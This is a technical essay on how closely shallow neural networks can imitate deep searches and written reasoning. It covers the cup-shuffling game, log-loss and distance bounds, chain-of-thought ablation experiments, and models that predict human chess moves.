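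*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result for filtered text. Suppose a program takes the output of an efficient language model and discards everything that fails an easy check. If P ≠ NP, then for some models and checks, no efficient autoregressive model can write exactly the texts that pass.

The task can be trivial when the solution comes first. Suppose every clause contains three variables. A shallow model can choose the value of each variable by a coin toss. For each clause, it then picks three variables at random. There are eight ways to choose which of them to negate, and the chosen values satisfy the clause in seven, so the model picks one of those seven at random. Every pair of a formula and a solution of a given size is then equally likely.

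But reversing these particular texts may not make them hard. In four of the seven permitted patterns, a given variable appears in the form that its value makes true, so a majority vote over the variable's appearances tends to reveal its value. If each variable appears in 2,000 clauses, the vote is wrong less than once in 100 million times, and a shallow circuit can take all the votes at once. NP-hardness guarantees only that some formulas are hard. Factoring and hashing are better evidence that order matters in practice, because cryptographers expect typical instances of them to be hard.

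Lin and colleagues also show that a model becomes much more powerful if it can write symbols and delete them before anyone sees the text. For example, it could write a solution, then a matching formula, then the solution again, and delete the first copy. This works only if the hidden symbols come before the visible ones, and deleting symbols from the end adds no power. The cup-game circuit works the same way, since it draws its arrangements before it writes any shuffles. But with hidden symbols, the probability of a visible text is a sum over everything that could have come before it, which can be too hard to compute.

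A model that predicts perfectly from left to right can be similarly useless in the other direction. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". The obvious method is to add up the probabilities of all texts that end that way, and under standard assumptions no efficient method exists in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise explains that next-token probabilities are quick to compute, but conditions on a complete text can be hard to impose exactly.

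### Counting and sampling

The probability 8/11 is a ratio of two counts, since $A_1$ is true in 8 of the 11 solutions. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that approximate counting and approximate sampling are equally hard for self-reducible problems, up to a polynomial factor. A problem is self-reducible if fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Satisfiability is an example, because fixing $A_1$ leaves a formula in the other variables.

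A program that can count solutions can also sample them. It counts the solutions with $A_1$ true and those with $A_1$ false, picks a value for $A_1$ with probability proportional to those counts, and then does the same for $A_2$ with $A_1$ fixed.

The other direction starts with a program that can draw random solutions. If we draw many, about 8/11 of them have $A_1$ true. If we fix $A_1$ as true and draw again, half have $A_2$ true. After fixing that too, half have $A_3$ true, and then half have $A_4$ true. The solution in which all four are true therefore has probability

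$$\tfrac{8}{11} \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac{1}{11}$$

so there are 11 solutions. In practice we only estimate the fractions, so the count is approximate. An autoregressive model that samples solutions uniformly makes this easier, because it states the fractions as next-token probabilities.

The theorem applies to samplers that accept any formula, including one with some variables already fixed. If a sampler picks the formula and solution together, we can't use it to count the solutions of a particular formula.

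Sampling by counting is sequential, because the odds for each variable depend on the values already chosen. *Quadratic Speedups in Parallel Sampling from Determinantal Distributions* (2022) notes that nobody knows a general reduction between sampling and counting that takes only polylogarithmic parallel time. The paper gives a roughly quadratic speedup for a special class of distributions.

### Writing many tokens at once

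In *Parallel Sampling via Counting*, Anari, Gao and Rubinstein (2024) ask how many rounds a program needs to sample a text of $n$ tokens from an arbitrary distribution. In each round, the program may make polynomially many queries to a model, each for the probability of a token given other tokens. For a neural network, a round corresponds to one forward pass on many inputs in parallel.

If the model can only predict the next token from a prefix, about $n$ rounds are necessary, ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose the distribution puts all its probability on one secret string of bits. Asking about a position far ahead helps only if the program has correctly guessed every bit in between, and a random guess of 20 bits is right only about once in a million tries.

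The program can finish in fewer rounds if it may fix tokens anywhere in the text. The algorithm of Anari and colleagues puts the positions in random order and guesses all the missing tokens independently, given the tokens fixed so far. It then checks in parallel what each token would have been if the model had filled in the positions one by one. It keeps the guesses up to the first mismatch and repeats. As more random positions become fixed, the remaining tokens depend less on one another on average, so longer runs of guesses pass the check. About $n^{2/3}$ rounds are enough, and every algorithm needs at least about $n^{1/3}$ in the worst case.

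| Length of text | Prefixes only | Any tokens fixed, enough rounds | Any tokens fixed, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

The lower bound uses a text whose positions fall into secret groups, each with a different number of parity rules. A question that fixes too many tokens almost certainly breaks a rule in the strictest group and returns zero, while one that fixes too few leaves the other tokens looking like coin tosses. The program therefore discovers about one group per round. The bound applies only to methods that treat the model as a black box, because a program that had the rules could solve them with fast parallel linear algebra.

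The number of rounds also doesn't measure the work needed to compute each answer. In the cup game, a program can fill in any $n$ of the $n+1$ tokens in one round, because they are independent, and request the last one in a second round. But that second answer is a product of $n$ shuffles, which a shallow network apparently can't compute.

Text diffusion models already write many tokens at once. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, usually 12 to 16. Besides the sampled tokens, each revision receives a list of numbers for every position that summarizes the probabilities from the previous revision. Later tokens can influence earlier ones, and Engels and colleagues found early evidence that the model sometimes reasons out of chronological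 order.

Over 48 revisions, their upper bound on the longest chain of operations between readable states is 28.6 times that of the matching autoregressive model. If we count the intermediate states as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position in those states didn't reduce performance on their tests, which suggests that most of the useful information can be expressed in tokens.

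The random starting block could, in principle, solve the problem of lost randomness. A diffusion model could treat its random tokens as the cup game's arrangements and replace them in one pass with the shuffles between neighboring arrangements. Standard training doesn't encourage this, because the noise in the training examples carries no information about the text the model has to recover. This method also wouldn't help if the prompt contained a list of shuffles, because the model would have to find the result of that particular list, and only the repeated passes would give it more serial depth.

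## How far from the true distribution must a shallow imitator be?

If a shallow network can't work out where a search will end, it must give the possible answers the wrong probabilities. The accuracy of the search and the ceiling of the task, which is the best accuracy any shallow circuit reaches, together set a lower limit on how wrong those probabilities are.

Suppose a search returns the correct answer 95% of the time and the ceiling is 60%. Drawing an answer from an imitator's probabilities takes one random number and some comparisons that can run in parallel. A shallow imitator together with its sampler is therefore still a shallow circuit, and its answers are correct at most 60% of the time. On average, the search gives the correct answer at least 0.35 more probability than the imitator does, so the average total variation distance between them is at least 0.35. In general, let $y^*(x)$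 be the correct answer to instance $x$, $a$ the accuracy of the search and $c$ the ceiling. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{TV}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x),\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_T(y^*(x)\mid x)-q(y^*(x)\mid x)\big]\;\ge\;a-c$$

This argument adapts one that He and colleagues make about written reasoning. It holds regardless of how the imitator was trained, because it concerns only what a shallow circuit can compute. It compares only how often answers are correct, so it gives no information about a search whose accuracy is at or below the ceiling.

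Because lookup tables would otherwise raise every ceiling to 1, He and colleagues fix a circuit depth $d$ and size $n^s$ before taking the best accuracy within those limits. A ceiling of 60% means that, for any fixed $d$ and $s$, no circuit within the limits exceeds 60% accuracy once the instances are long enough.

A shallow imitator cannot give the correct answer a probability of 0.60 on every instance, though that would be consistent with an average distance of 0.35. If it did, a circuit that picked the imitator's most likely answer would always be right, and that circuit would also be shallow. On at least 40% of instances, therefore, some other answer is at least as likely as the correct one, so the correct answer has a probability of at most 1/2.

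### The cost in log loss

In training, the more useful figure is the excess log loss, the amount by which an imitator's average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one. Theorists call this excess the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Pinsker's inequality, which Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, use to relate the two measures, gives

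$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)^2$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The average of the squared distances is at least the square of the average distance, so the search in the example costs a shallow imitator at least $2\times0.35^2=0.245$ nats per answer.

That figure is too low, because Pinsker's inequality has to hold for every pair of distributions at that distance. A sharper bound records only whether each answer is correct. Throwing away detail can't increase the KL divergence, so the excess loss is at least

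$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.60}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.40}\approx0.333\text{ nats}$$

If the search is always right, the same calculation gives a lower bound of $\ln(1/c)$ on a shallow imitator's loss. In the restricted cup game, the ceiling $c$ on long random lists is about 1/60, so the loss is at least about $\ln 60$, or 4.09 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of only 1.93 nats. An imitator that ignores the shuffles and gives every arrangement a probability of 1/60 has a loss of exactly $\ln 60$, so it is about as good as a shallow imitator can be.

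Errors in the search reduce the gap without lowering the imitator's loss. Suppose a player follows the cups correctly nine times in ten and otherwise names one of the other 59 arrangements at random. The lowest possible loss rises from 0 to 0.73 nats because the player is partly unpredictable. The best shallow imitator still has a loss of about 4.09 nats, so its excess loss is 3.36 nats and its distance from the true distribution is 0.88.

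A training curve may hardly show this failure. In a text that lists 100 random shuffles and then the result, every model has a loss of 4.09 nats on each shuffle, because the shuffles are unpredictable. A model that follows the shuffles and one that guesses the result differ only in their loss on the last token. Averaged over all 101 tokens, their losses are 4.05 and 4.09 nats, a difference of 1%.

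### Ceilings for different games

The cup game has a very low ceiling, but small changes to the rules can raise it to 1. He and colleagues compare several versions. In the first row of the table, each move turns a 60-position dial by some number of places. The second game combines even shuffles of four cups with a five-position dial.

| Game | Possible answers | Ceiling on long lists | Lowest loss for a shallow imitator |
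|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with 60 positions | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Four cups and a small dial | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Five cups, all shuffles | 120 | 1/60 | 4.09 nats |
| Five cups, even shuffles | 60 | 1/60 | 4.09 nats |
| The same, with nearly all lists containing at most three shuffles that move a cup | 60 | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

The moves are uniformly random except in the last row. In that row, a shallow circuit can find the few shuffles that matter and use a lookup table to combine them. This game is still inherently serial in He and colleagues' sense, but an imitator would rarely get a list it couldn't solve.

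With all 120 shuffles allowed, a shallow circuit can count how many shuffles in the list are odd, meaning each amounts to an odd number of swaps. The count shows whether the final arrangement is odd or even, which rules out half of the answers. The circuit's best possible accuracy is therefore twice that of a blind guess, so the task is average-case serial but not maximally serial. The restricted game doesn't have this shortcut.

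Both 1/60 ceilings assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. Under that assumption, Miles and Viola's 2013 theorem shows that shallow circuits can't distinguish uniformly random lists of even shuffles from random lists that all lead to one chosen arrangement. The ceiling for the restricted game follows from this theorem. He et al. also give their own proof, which turns a small advantage on random lists into a complete solution.

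Suppose a shallow circuit were right noticeably more than one time in 60. To solve an arbitrary list $g_1,\dots,g_n$, draw random even shuffles $h_0,\dots,h_n$ and replace each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1}g_ih_i$. All the random shuffles cancel in the product except the first and the last:

$$h_0^{-1}g_1h_1\cdot h_1^{-1}g_2h_2\cdots h_{n-1}^{-1}g_nh_n=h_0^{-1}\,(g_1g_2\cdots g_n)\,h_n$$

The disguised list is uniformly random whatever the original was, so the circuit keeps its advantage. Removing $h_0$ and $h_n$ turns its answer into a guess about the original. The proof repeats this with many disguises in parallel and compares the frequencies of the guesses with a stored table of the circuit's usual errors. Only the correct arrangement fits the table. The whole procedure is still shallow, so a shallow circuit would solve every list, which contradicts the conjecture. With all 120 shuffles, the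 comparison can fail, because a circuit that computes only whether the answer is odd or even produces the same frequencies for 60 different arrangements.

Under the usual form of the conjecture, every family of shallow circuits fails at infinitely many list lengths. He et al. make the slightly stronger assumption that every family fails at all sufficiently large lengths. No conjecture is needed for transformers whose precision limits them to AC0. AC0 circuits do almost no better than a coin toss at guessing the parity of a long random string, so such a transformer has a log loss of about $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, on the parity bit.

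### Imitating the written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, intermediate text that it reads back before it answers. He and colleagues prove three theorems about such chains. All three rely on the fact that a constant number of forward passes is still shallow. Ten passes in a row are about ten times as deep as one, but that depth doesn't grow with the input. Copying text between passes and drawing tokens at random add only constant depth. The computation also stays shallow if each pass outputs lists of numbers for the next one instead of tokens.

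The Necessity theorem concerns a model that has finished its chain. If someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question, the passes that wrote the chain no longer influence the answer. The remaining computation is shallow, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for shallow computations.

The Depth theorem concerns a shallow imitator that tries to write the chain itself. For an instance $x$, let $h_x(c)$ be the probability that the model answers correctly after reading chain $c$. The model's accuracy is the average of $h_x(c)$ over its own chains. With the imitator's chains, the accuracy is the average of the same function over a different distribution. The function lies between 0 and 1, so on each instance the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions. Let $\eta$ be the average of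 that distance over instances. The accuracy with the imitator's chains is then at least the model's accuracy minus $\eta$. But writing a chain with a shallow imitator and then answering in one pass is a shallow procedure, so

$$\text{accuracy}-\eta\;\le\;\text{ceiling},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad\eta\;\ge\;\text{accuracy}-\text{ceiling}$$

For final answers, $h_x$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, which gives the bound at the start of this section.

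The bound is probably far from tight for long chains. Two texts that make the same argument in different words count as different outcomes, so two models that reason in the same way but never produce the same text are at distance 1. He and colleagues remove part of this effect by showing that the theorem still holds when we ignore any part of the chain that a shallow circuit could fill in from the rest.

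The Locality theorem covers the step after the chain. The model produces its answer in one more pass, so a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the problem and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does.

### Accuracy without the chain

He and colleagues tested the theorems on small transformers trained to play the cup game. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle were always right on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy on the restricted game fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.67% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers were right 71% to 80% of the time with their chains of thought and at most 1.9% of the time without them.

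They also trained models to answer in one pass, giving them the correct arrangement at every position as a training target. Models with two layers could follow about 8 shuffles, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. These numbers hardly changed when the list got longer. Each doubling of the layers multiplied the number of shuffles by almost four, more than the doubling expected if every layer handled a fixed number. With eight layers, accuracy on lists of 64 shuffles was still 89%, so a ceiling of 1/60 for long lists is a poor estimate of accuracy on lists this short.

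Low accuracy doesn't prove that a task has a low ceiling, because training can fail to find a solution that exists, as it did in two cases. The game with four cups and a small dial has a ceiling of 1, but one-pass models reached only 25% on lists of 128 moves. They learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed among the four remaining possibilities. Four-layer models that wrote down only every second arrangement did no better than guessing, although one pass can easily combine two shuffles.

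The tests on larger models have the same problem. He and colleagues described the restricted game in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest solved 62% of lists with four moves when it could use its chain of thought, and 1% when filler replaced the chain. But accuracy fell just as far on the two games with a ceiling of 1, which the researchers hadn't expected. These models seem to work through every game step by step, even when a shortcut exists. The theorems only limit how well a model can do without its chain, so a model may do worse than the limit allows.

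The ceiling on a shallow imitator's accuracy is unknown for real mathematics problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition-style problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler reduced the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 set and 69 on the 2025 set. If its remaining accuracy were the ceiling, a shallow imitator of Qwen3-32B would be at a distance of at least 0.82 from it on the 2024 problems. But the remaining accuracy is only a lower bound on the ceiling, because these models learned to answer after a long chain, and a network trained to answer immediately might do better.

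Further tests show how the answer gets into the chain. Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the 2024 AIME problems after reading the first quarter, half and three quarters of its chain, and those parts already stated the correct answer for 16%, 38% and 68%. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. The drop from shuffling tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may only reflect how one particular model reads. He and colleagues prove that two models can write identical chains and respond in opposite ways when someone shuffles them.

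Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, derive a similar limit for searches that backtrack. If the number of layers limits how deep a search tree one forward pass can handle, as they assume, then the error rate on deeper trees can't fall below a certain level, however wide the network is. They trained 54 transformers on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Doubling the width at a fixed depth changed the best accuracy by less than one percentage point.

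Results from 54 models only weakly support the idea that width can't replace depth. All 54 stayed below the predicted accuracy limit, but Zhang and colleagues had fitted the limit to those same models. Deep networks beat wide ones by up to 11 points when the model encoded each token's absolute position. With rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, the gap shrank to less than one point. Much of the apparent benefit of depth may therefore have come from how the wide networks handled positions.

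### Deterministic results that look random

When a predictor can't compute an answer, it does best to spread its probability over the answers it can't rule out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much a given class of predictors can learn from an input. For a class $\mathcal{V}$, they define the conditional $\mathcal{V}$-entropy as the lowest log loss that any member of the class achieves:

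$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to $y$ after receiving $x$. The $\mathcal{V}$-information from $X$ to $Y$ is the reduction in loss that the input makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, these are Shannon entropy and mutual information. If it contains only shallow circuits of fixed depth and size, the smallest excess loss of a shallow imitator is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ minus the Shannon conditional entropy.

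In the restricted cup game, the shuffles determine the result, so they contain all $\log_2 60\approx5.9$ bits of information about it. A shallow predictor's loss is about 5.9 bits with or without the shuffles, so its $\mathcal{V}$-information is almost zero. When all 120 shuffles are allowed, they contain 6.9 bits about the result, and a shallow predictor can use exactly one of those bits, which is whether the result is odd or even.

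Processing an input can increase the $\mathcal{V}$-information it contains about something else, although it can never increase the Shannon information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message contains the same Shannon information as the original, but a language model can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. In the cup game, writing the intermediate arrangements next to the shuffles also increases the $\mathcal{V}$-information, because a shallow predictor can then copy the last arrangement.

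Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also measure how much structure a limited predictor has to learn. They consider all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimizes

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is its average log loss. For the best program, these are called the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy of the data. For example, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and almost the maximum time-bounded entropy, because a very short program that treats every bit as a coin toss predicts the output almost as well as any other program within the time limit.

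Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, which takes only $48\times64=3{,}072$ applications of a simple rule to compute. They soon predicted the result perfectly under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30, as if the result were random. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly with more training computation.

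In another experiment, a transformer predicted eight steps of Rule 30 as well as any predictor could. A limit on serial depth could explain the contrast, but so could a failure of training, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. The paper's theorems concern total running time rather than depth, but Finzi and colleagues suggest that the difference between fixed and variable depth may matter in a similar way.

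The results for rule 54 show that a predictor can do something between simulation and guessing. The automaton produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can predict where they will end up without computing every step. This takes a longer program than the rule, because the program has to include the different patterns and the results of their collisions. Finzi and colleagues also trained a model that wrote out the intermediate rows. With little computation, it did worse than the model that predicted the final row directly. Beyond a certain amount, it suddenly did better and its epiplexity fell, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

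### Right about the rate, wrong about the instances

*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) reviews a theorem about polynomial-size circuits that predict short answers. If no such circuit can predict an answer with accuracy above $c$, then there is a substitute answer that no polynomial-size circuit can distinguish from the real one, and even a predictor with unlimited computation couldn't guess the substitute with accuracy above $c$. When predictors are scored by KL divergence, the best efficient one draws its answers from a substitute of this kind. These results don't cover shallow circuits, but for the restricted cup game the theorem of Miles and Viola has the same consequence, with a uniformly random arrangement as the substitute.

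*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) turns this idea into a standard for predictors, using a collection of tests that each accept or reject an instance paired with an outcome. A predictor meets the standard if every test accepts real outcomes about as often as outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities. For example, if one test checks whether a particular chess move was played and another checks whether it was played in an endgame, the predictor must get both frequencies approximately right, but it doesn't have to be right about any single position.

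Consider a deterministic search that fails on 50 of 1,000 instances, with no pattern that a shallow circuit can detect. An imitator that gives every instance a 5% chance of failure matches the search's failure rate, both overall and in every large group of instances that a shallow circuit can pick out. But if it chooses its failures at random with that probability, only two or three of its roughly 50 failures will fall on instances where the search fails. Its log loss is 0.20 nats per instance, compared with zero for a perfect predictor, and its probabilities differ from the true ones by 0.095 on average.

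A shallow imitator can match the search's rate of correct answers only up to the ceiling on shallow circuits' accuracy. If the search is right 55% of the time and some shallow circuit is right 60% of the time, an imitator can lower its accuracy to 55% by sometimes giving a wrong answer. If the search is right 95% of the time and the ceiling is lower, the imitator can't match that accuracy, but it may still give each answer as often as the search does. In the restricted cup game, both the search and a uniform guesser return each arrangement one time in 60, and no shallow test can distinguish their answers on long random lists. Someone who follows the cups through a single list will catch the guesser 59 times out of 60.

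## Can an imitator reproduce the mistakes as well as the successes?

An imitator must determine how a search goes wrong in each case if it is to fail on the same problems, and not just equally often. The amount of computation this takes depends on the cause of the error.

| Cause of the error | Example | What an imitator has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty evaluation rule | A chess program counts pieces and ignores an exposed king | The faulty score of every position the program compares |
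| Exhausted budget | The program stops just before the opponent's winning reply | Which positions the program reached before it stopped |
| Unlucky random choice | In the small game, the search happens to look at the 9 behind move a | The probability of each choice |
| Tie broken by convention | A good move and a bad one score the same, and the program returns the first on its list | The exact scores and the order of the list |

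A faulty evaluation rule is often the easiest cause of mistakes to imitate, because a network can learn a wrong formula as readily as a right one. Tie-breaking is harder to imitate. A difference of a hundredth of a pawn breaks a tie, so rough estimates of the scores aren't enough, and a fixed order of preference also makes some greedy searches P-complete to predict. Randomness limits every imitator, because no amount of computation is enough to predict which runs of the small game will end in move a.

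Many errors have more than one cause. Move a in the small game results from both an unlucky choice and an exhausted budget.

### The poisoned pawn

Suppose a chess program looks two half-moves ahead (its own move and the opponent's reply) and then counts material, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. Its queen can take a pawn. The opponent can't recapture immediately, but can trap the queen and capture it a move later. The program's best alternative is a quiet move that keeps material even. The table shows what happens at different search depths, assuming 30 legal moves at every turn.

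| Half-moves searched | Score for taking the pawn | Score for the quiet move | Choice | Final positions to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | Takes the pawn | 30 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | Takes the pawn | 900 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | Takes the pawn | 27,000 |
| 4 | −8 | 0 | Quiet move | 810,000 |

To predict the blunder at depth two, an imitator has to establish that the queen can take the pawn, that no reply wins material back, and that no other move scores more than +1, but it doesn't have to find the trap. Predicting that the program declines the pawn at depth four requires finding the trap or recognizing it from some feature of the position. If the imitator replays the search in full, predicting the stronger program's good move takes 900 times as much computation as predicting the weaker program's blunder.

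As the search gets deeper, the circuit's serial depth grows much more slowly than its size. The circuit can make all the comparisons at one level at the same time, as in the small game, so each extra half-move adds one round of comparisons but multiplies the number of positions by 30. A board with $n$ squares allows at most about $n^2$ moves per turn, so for any fixed search depth the number of positions is polynomial in $n$, and a shallow circuit can replay the whole search, including its blunders. A real network is likely to reach its size limit before its depth limit, since eight half-moves lead to 656 billion positions.

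Chess programs search that far by skipping moves that can't affect the result, a method called alpha-beta pruning. If the program examines the best moves first, pruning reduces the 810,000 positions to 1,799. It doesn't change which move a search of fixed depth returns, so an imitator of such a search can ignore pruning.

When a program has a time limit instead of a fixed horizon, pruning determines how deep it searches. With time for 100,000 positions, it finds the trap if it examines moves in a good order and takes the pawn if the order is bad. An imitator has to predict how much the program skipped, which depends on the results of its earlier comparisons. Errors under a time limit are therefore probably harder to predict than errors from a fixed horizon, though nobody has proved this for chess programs.

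A mistake can also be harder to predict than the right answer. Suppose a pawn needs five moves to promote to a queen, and only the enemy king could stop it. Chess players can tell by counting whether the king arrives in time. If the king is too late, pushing the pawn wins, and an imitator of a perfect player can predict that move without searching. A program that looks six half-moves ahead doesn't reach the promotion, which comes on the ninth. It chooses by small differences between the positions it reaches, and an imitator needs those differences to predict whether the program pushes the pawn or wastes a move. Similarly, the textbook matching program's final answer is easy to predict if there is only one solution, but its half-finished assignment after a fixed number of steps depends on which steps it took.

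### Noise or a short horizon

The Boltzmann model, a common model of imperfect decisions, treats mistakes as noise. It gives an option of value $V$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 0.5$ and values in pawns, a modeled player choosing between the two moves in the example takes the poisoned pawn only 1.8% of the time, because that move is really worth −8. The two-half-move program takes it every time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0 raises the model's probability to its maximum of 50%, but the model then chooses at random in every other position too.

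Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace the noise with a search of unknown length:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_b p(b)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ after searching for $b$ steps, and $p(b)$ is how often it uses that budget. Fitting $p$ to the agent's behavior gives an estimate of how far it looks ahead. Trying every budget takes little more computation than trying the largest one, because a search that can stop at any time also produces a result for each smaller budget as it runs.

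The test used five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new situations, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a search that always looked 20 moves ahead. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of $\beta$ hardly differed between agents. The test favored the budget model because its equations had generated the data.

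Jacob and colleagues report that the budget model matched or outperformed the Boltzmann model on human data from a color-naming game and chess, and that the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill. This supports the idea that people's errors come partly from limited search. But the Boltzmann model is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show that an imitator has to repeat the search. A large neural network can learn which mistakes people make without searching or using a formula for noise.

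### Predicting human moves

Most of the evidence on such networks comes from chess, where records of millions of online games include the players' moves and ratings. Ratings on the Elo scale run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that each imitate players in a narrow rating range. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the set with one network that takes both players' ratings as input and, like Maia, predicts moves without search.

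Two later projects improved on these early results. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a transformer that reads a game as a list of moves and can also search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a transformer that treats the 64 squares as tokens and doesn't search. *Chessformer* compared the models on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out opening moves and moves made under severe time pressure.

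| Model | Parameters | Search | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search (2024) | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version (2026) | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version (2026) | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

Some of the improvement comes from extra information, because Maia and Maia-2 receive only the current position, while Allie and Maia-3 also receive earlier ones. Still, a network that chooses its move in a single pass achieved the best result.

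Adding search to a given network can nevertheless help. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the original Maia networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores promising lines of play and averages their estimated results. They used 50 explorations per move. The search approximately maximizes

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\pi(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$$

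where $\pi(a)$ is the probability the search gives to move $a$, $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of the move, and $\tau$ is the network's own prediction of human play. A large $\lambda$ keeps the search close to human habits, and a small one lets it pursue the best result.

With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the match rate rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated about 1100, from 52.4% to 52.9% at 1500, and from 53.2% to 54.3% at 1900. The log loss fell at 1500 and 1900, so the search also improved the probabilities of the less likely moves. The gains were larger in slower games. For 1900-rated players, they grew from 0.8 percentage points with three minutes per player to 2.2 points with fifteen minutes and fifteen extra seconds per move. One would expect this pattern if stronger players, and players with more time, searched further.

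Giving the search too much freedom made its predictions worse. At the setting closest to pure optimization, it scored 94% against the 1900 network but matched only 52.4% of human moves, fewer than the network alone. Strong search was also a poor substitute for human search in Go. Jacob and colleagues tested versions of KataGo ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, and these matched only 35% to 43% of professional moves, compared with 57.8% for a network trained to imitate professionals.

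Allie's search is closer to a person's. A separate output predicts how long a human would think about the position, and Allie searches in proportion to that time, averaging 50 explorations per move. The predicted times correlate with the real ones at 0.70. This adaptive search hardly changed Allie's match rate, which improved only for players rated 2300 and above, but it greatly changed Allie's results in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a 2136-rated player without search and a 2528-rated player with it.

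Random sampling explains only part of that weakness. When Allie always played its most likely move for a 2500-rated player, it still performed at only 2260. Such a difference can be hard to see in match rates, because one extra blunder in a 40-move game may lose the game but lowers the rate by at most 2.5 points. The search mainly removed blunders that strong players don't make, so it helped Allie imitate their successes.

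### Which moves does search help predict?

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests more directly what search adds. It takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, scores them with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, and trains a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. To isolate the effect of the search, Carlson trained two versions on the same games, one with the engine's scores and one without. The scores reduced log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% above 3000. The version without scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%.

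The results differ greatly depending on whether the human played a good move. A favorite counts as "refuted" here if Stockfish rates it at least a pawn worse than the best of the 16 moves.

| Human's move | Maia-3's favorite move | Positions | Reduction in log loss from the engine's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's first choice | Refuted | 886 | 41.3% |
| Stockfish's first choice | Sound | 23,317 | 21.4% |
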